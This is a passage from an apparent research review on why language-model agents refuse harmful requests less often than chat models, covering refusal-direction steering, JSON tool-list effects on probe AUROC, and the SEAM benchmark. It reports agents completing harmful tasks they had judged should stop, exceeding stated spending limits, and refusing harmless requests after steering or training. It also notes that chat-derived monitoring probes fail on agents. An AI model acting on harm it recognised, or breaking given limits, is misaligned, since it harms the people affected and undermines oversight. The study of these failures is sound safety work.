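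The researchers also restored the projection in tool runs to its value for the matching chat prompt. This prevented 13% of unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma. In most of these cases the model made no call at all, so the researchers suggest that the direction affects whether a model acts but not how safely it acts. However, making no call is the right response when a user asks for a patient's restricted record. The effect is selective only if the model still makes calls for harmless requests.

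Steering provides that comparison. The table lists the strengths at which the models' output was still coherent, starting with no steering:

| Model | Harmful prompts with an unsafe call | Harmless prompts with a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27% → 17% → 1% | 51% → 52% → 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% → 36% → 2% | 93% → 71% → 12% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54% → 39% → 24% | 66% → 63% → 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% → 4% | 39% → 7% |
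| Command R 7B | 12% → 4% | 42% → 40% |

Weak steering was somewhat selective in Mistral, reducing unsafe calls by more than a third without reducing harmless tool use. At the higher strength, Mistral and Llama almost stopped using tools. Command R kept its harmless tool calls, but refused 18% of harmless prompts, up from 3%. A tool call must follow an exact format, so strong steering along any direction might prevent calls without making the model more cautious.

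### The format of the tool list

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several differences between agent prompts and chat prompts, one at a time. They took 400 harmful requests to agents and had another model rewrite each as a harmless request involving the same tools. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in a chat prompt and 3% of the same requests in an agent prompt.

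The researchers computed a refusal direction from the chat prompts and measured how well it separated new harmful and harmless requests as they added each part of the agent's prompt. They then changed the tool list in two ways. One version gave the same information in plain text. The other kept the JSON format, which marks each input and its type with labels and brackets, but replaced the descriptions with nonsense words.

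| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Instructions for using tools added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool list in JSON added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Tool list in plain text instead | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Tool list in JSON with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The values are AUROCs. The tool list caused the largest drop in all three models, and rewriting it as plain text reversed most of that drop. Using nonsense words in the list made little difference, so the format matters much more than what the tools do. With a chat prompt of similar length, the AUROC was at least 0.867, which rules out length as the main cause. The researchers suggest that models learn during training to follow a JSON tool list with a tool call, so the format becomes a cue to act.

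A steering experiment suggests that the JSON format itself makes the model refuse less. The researchers calculated the average change in activations from plain text to JSON and subtracted it while Llama processed harmful agent prompts. At a moderate strength, refusals rose from 5% to 47.5% and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. At twice that strength, 77.5% of the outputs were unusable. The researchers did not report results for subtracting a random vector of the same size, so part of the improvement could come from disrupting tool calls in general.

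These results are a problem for monitoring agents with a direction derived from chat. They are also hard to explain if the direction represents only harm, because brackets and labels don't change how harmful a request is. A direction that partly represents the coming response would be sensitive to anything that makes a tool call more likely.

### Harm that a model misses and harm that it ignores

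None of the three studies cleanly separates harmfulness from refusal. The September study tries to, but its two directions nearly coincide. The other two studies each use one direction, computed from harmful and harmless requests just before the answer. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.69 to 0.86 with a direction that separates refused harmful requests from answered ones. When the signal along such a direction weakens in an agent, the model may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it but not refused.

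If a model recognises that a drug handoff is harmful in chat but not when it has an email tool, its category of harm is less abstract than the few-categories reading requires. This could still fit the simple-output reading, which allows the processing before a refusal to vary. If the model recognises the harm in both settings and sends the emails anyway, it may well have a general category of harm, but that category doesn't determine what it does. The simple-output reading would explain this easily, because training on chat would have connected the category to a written refusal.

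A direct test would apply one frozen harmfulness probe at the last token of the request, with and without tools in the prompt. Until someone does this, the best evidence comes from asking models about harm and observing their behavior.

Pan, Yang and colleagues asked models whether an agent's request was unsafe before letting them act on it. With this check, the models refused an average of 70.6% of AgentHarm's harmful requests when the tool list was in plain text, compared with 45.0% when it was in JSON. The format therefore seems to affect the models' stated judgement as well as their actions. The effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B refused 6.2% of the requests with JSON and 72.2% with plain text, while GPT-5.4 mini refused less with plain text (57.4%) than with JSON (66.4%).

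*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared judgement and action in more detail. Its agents handle ordinary office tasks in which the harm is apparent only when the agent combines information from two pages. For example, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. The hot tub is at 40 °C according to one page, and according to another, she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

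The researchers showed models the pages from each task and asked whether to proceed. For models that reasoned before answering, the answer was to stop in 90% to 97% of harmful cases and 9% to 15% of harmless ones. As agents, the same models still carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful tasks, and for more than four-fifths of those, their answer had been to stop. Without reasoning, the models' answer was to stop in 62% to 73% of harmful cases but also in 38% to 44% of harmless ones, so they were poor at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones even when only asked whether to proceed.

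A correct answer about the pages doesn't show that the agent recognised the harm while it was working. The researchers also paused DeepSeek V4.1 just before the final click and asked whether to continue. It said to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful cases when the booking site's own record contained the personal information, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read the information earlier in an email. In other runs, a later version of DeepSeek clearly did notice the conflict, writing it down in at least 81% of those where it went on to cause harm.

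The gap between judgement and action extends beyond harmful tasks. When the pages contained a spending limit instead of a health risk, DeepSeek exceeded it in 92.6% of runs with reasoning and in all runs without it. The gap also varies between models. The Claude and GPT models in the study carried out at most 3.6% of the harmful tasks, although in three of the five setups they completed fewer than two-thirds of the harmless ones.

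In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) report some evidence that models connect harm to their tool calls as well as to written refusals. They gave seven open models a tool for fetching a web page. The models often fetched the page for a harmful request, and in 33.6% of those cases they also wrote a refusal in the same turn. Replacing the requested action with a neutral one changed the share of requests that led to a tool call by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for replacing the topic, so the decision to call the tool depends on more than whether the topic is alarming.

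Steering along a direction for written refusals affected these calls inconsistently. Compared with steering along a random direction, it reduced their rate by 71 points in Mistral Nemo, 33 in Hermes 3 and 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but increased it by 12 in Qwen2.5 7B. In the other three models, the rate was too close to a limit for the test to be informative.

The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests with plain written refusals and 80 harmless requests with answers. The training data contained no tool calls, but harmful calls still fell by 20 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo. All three models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Training that taught only an opening such as "I cannot" should not have had this effect, unless the opening replaced the call. The harmless requests were an easy test of over-refusal because they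 only asked for a summary of the page. Even so, Granite 3.1 and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests after the same training.
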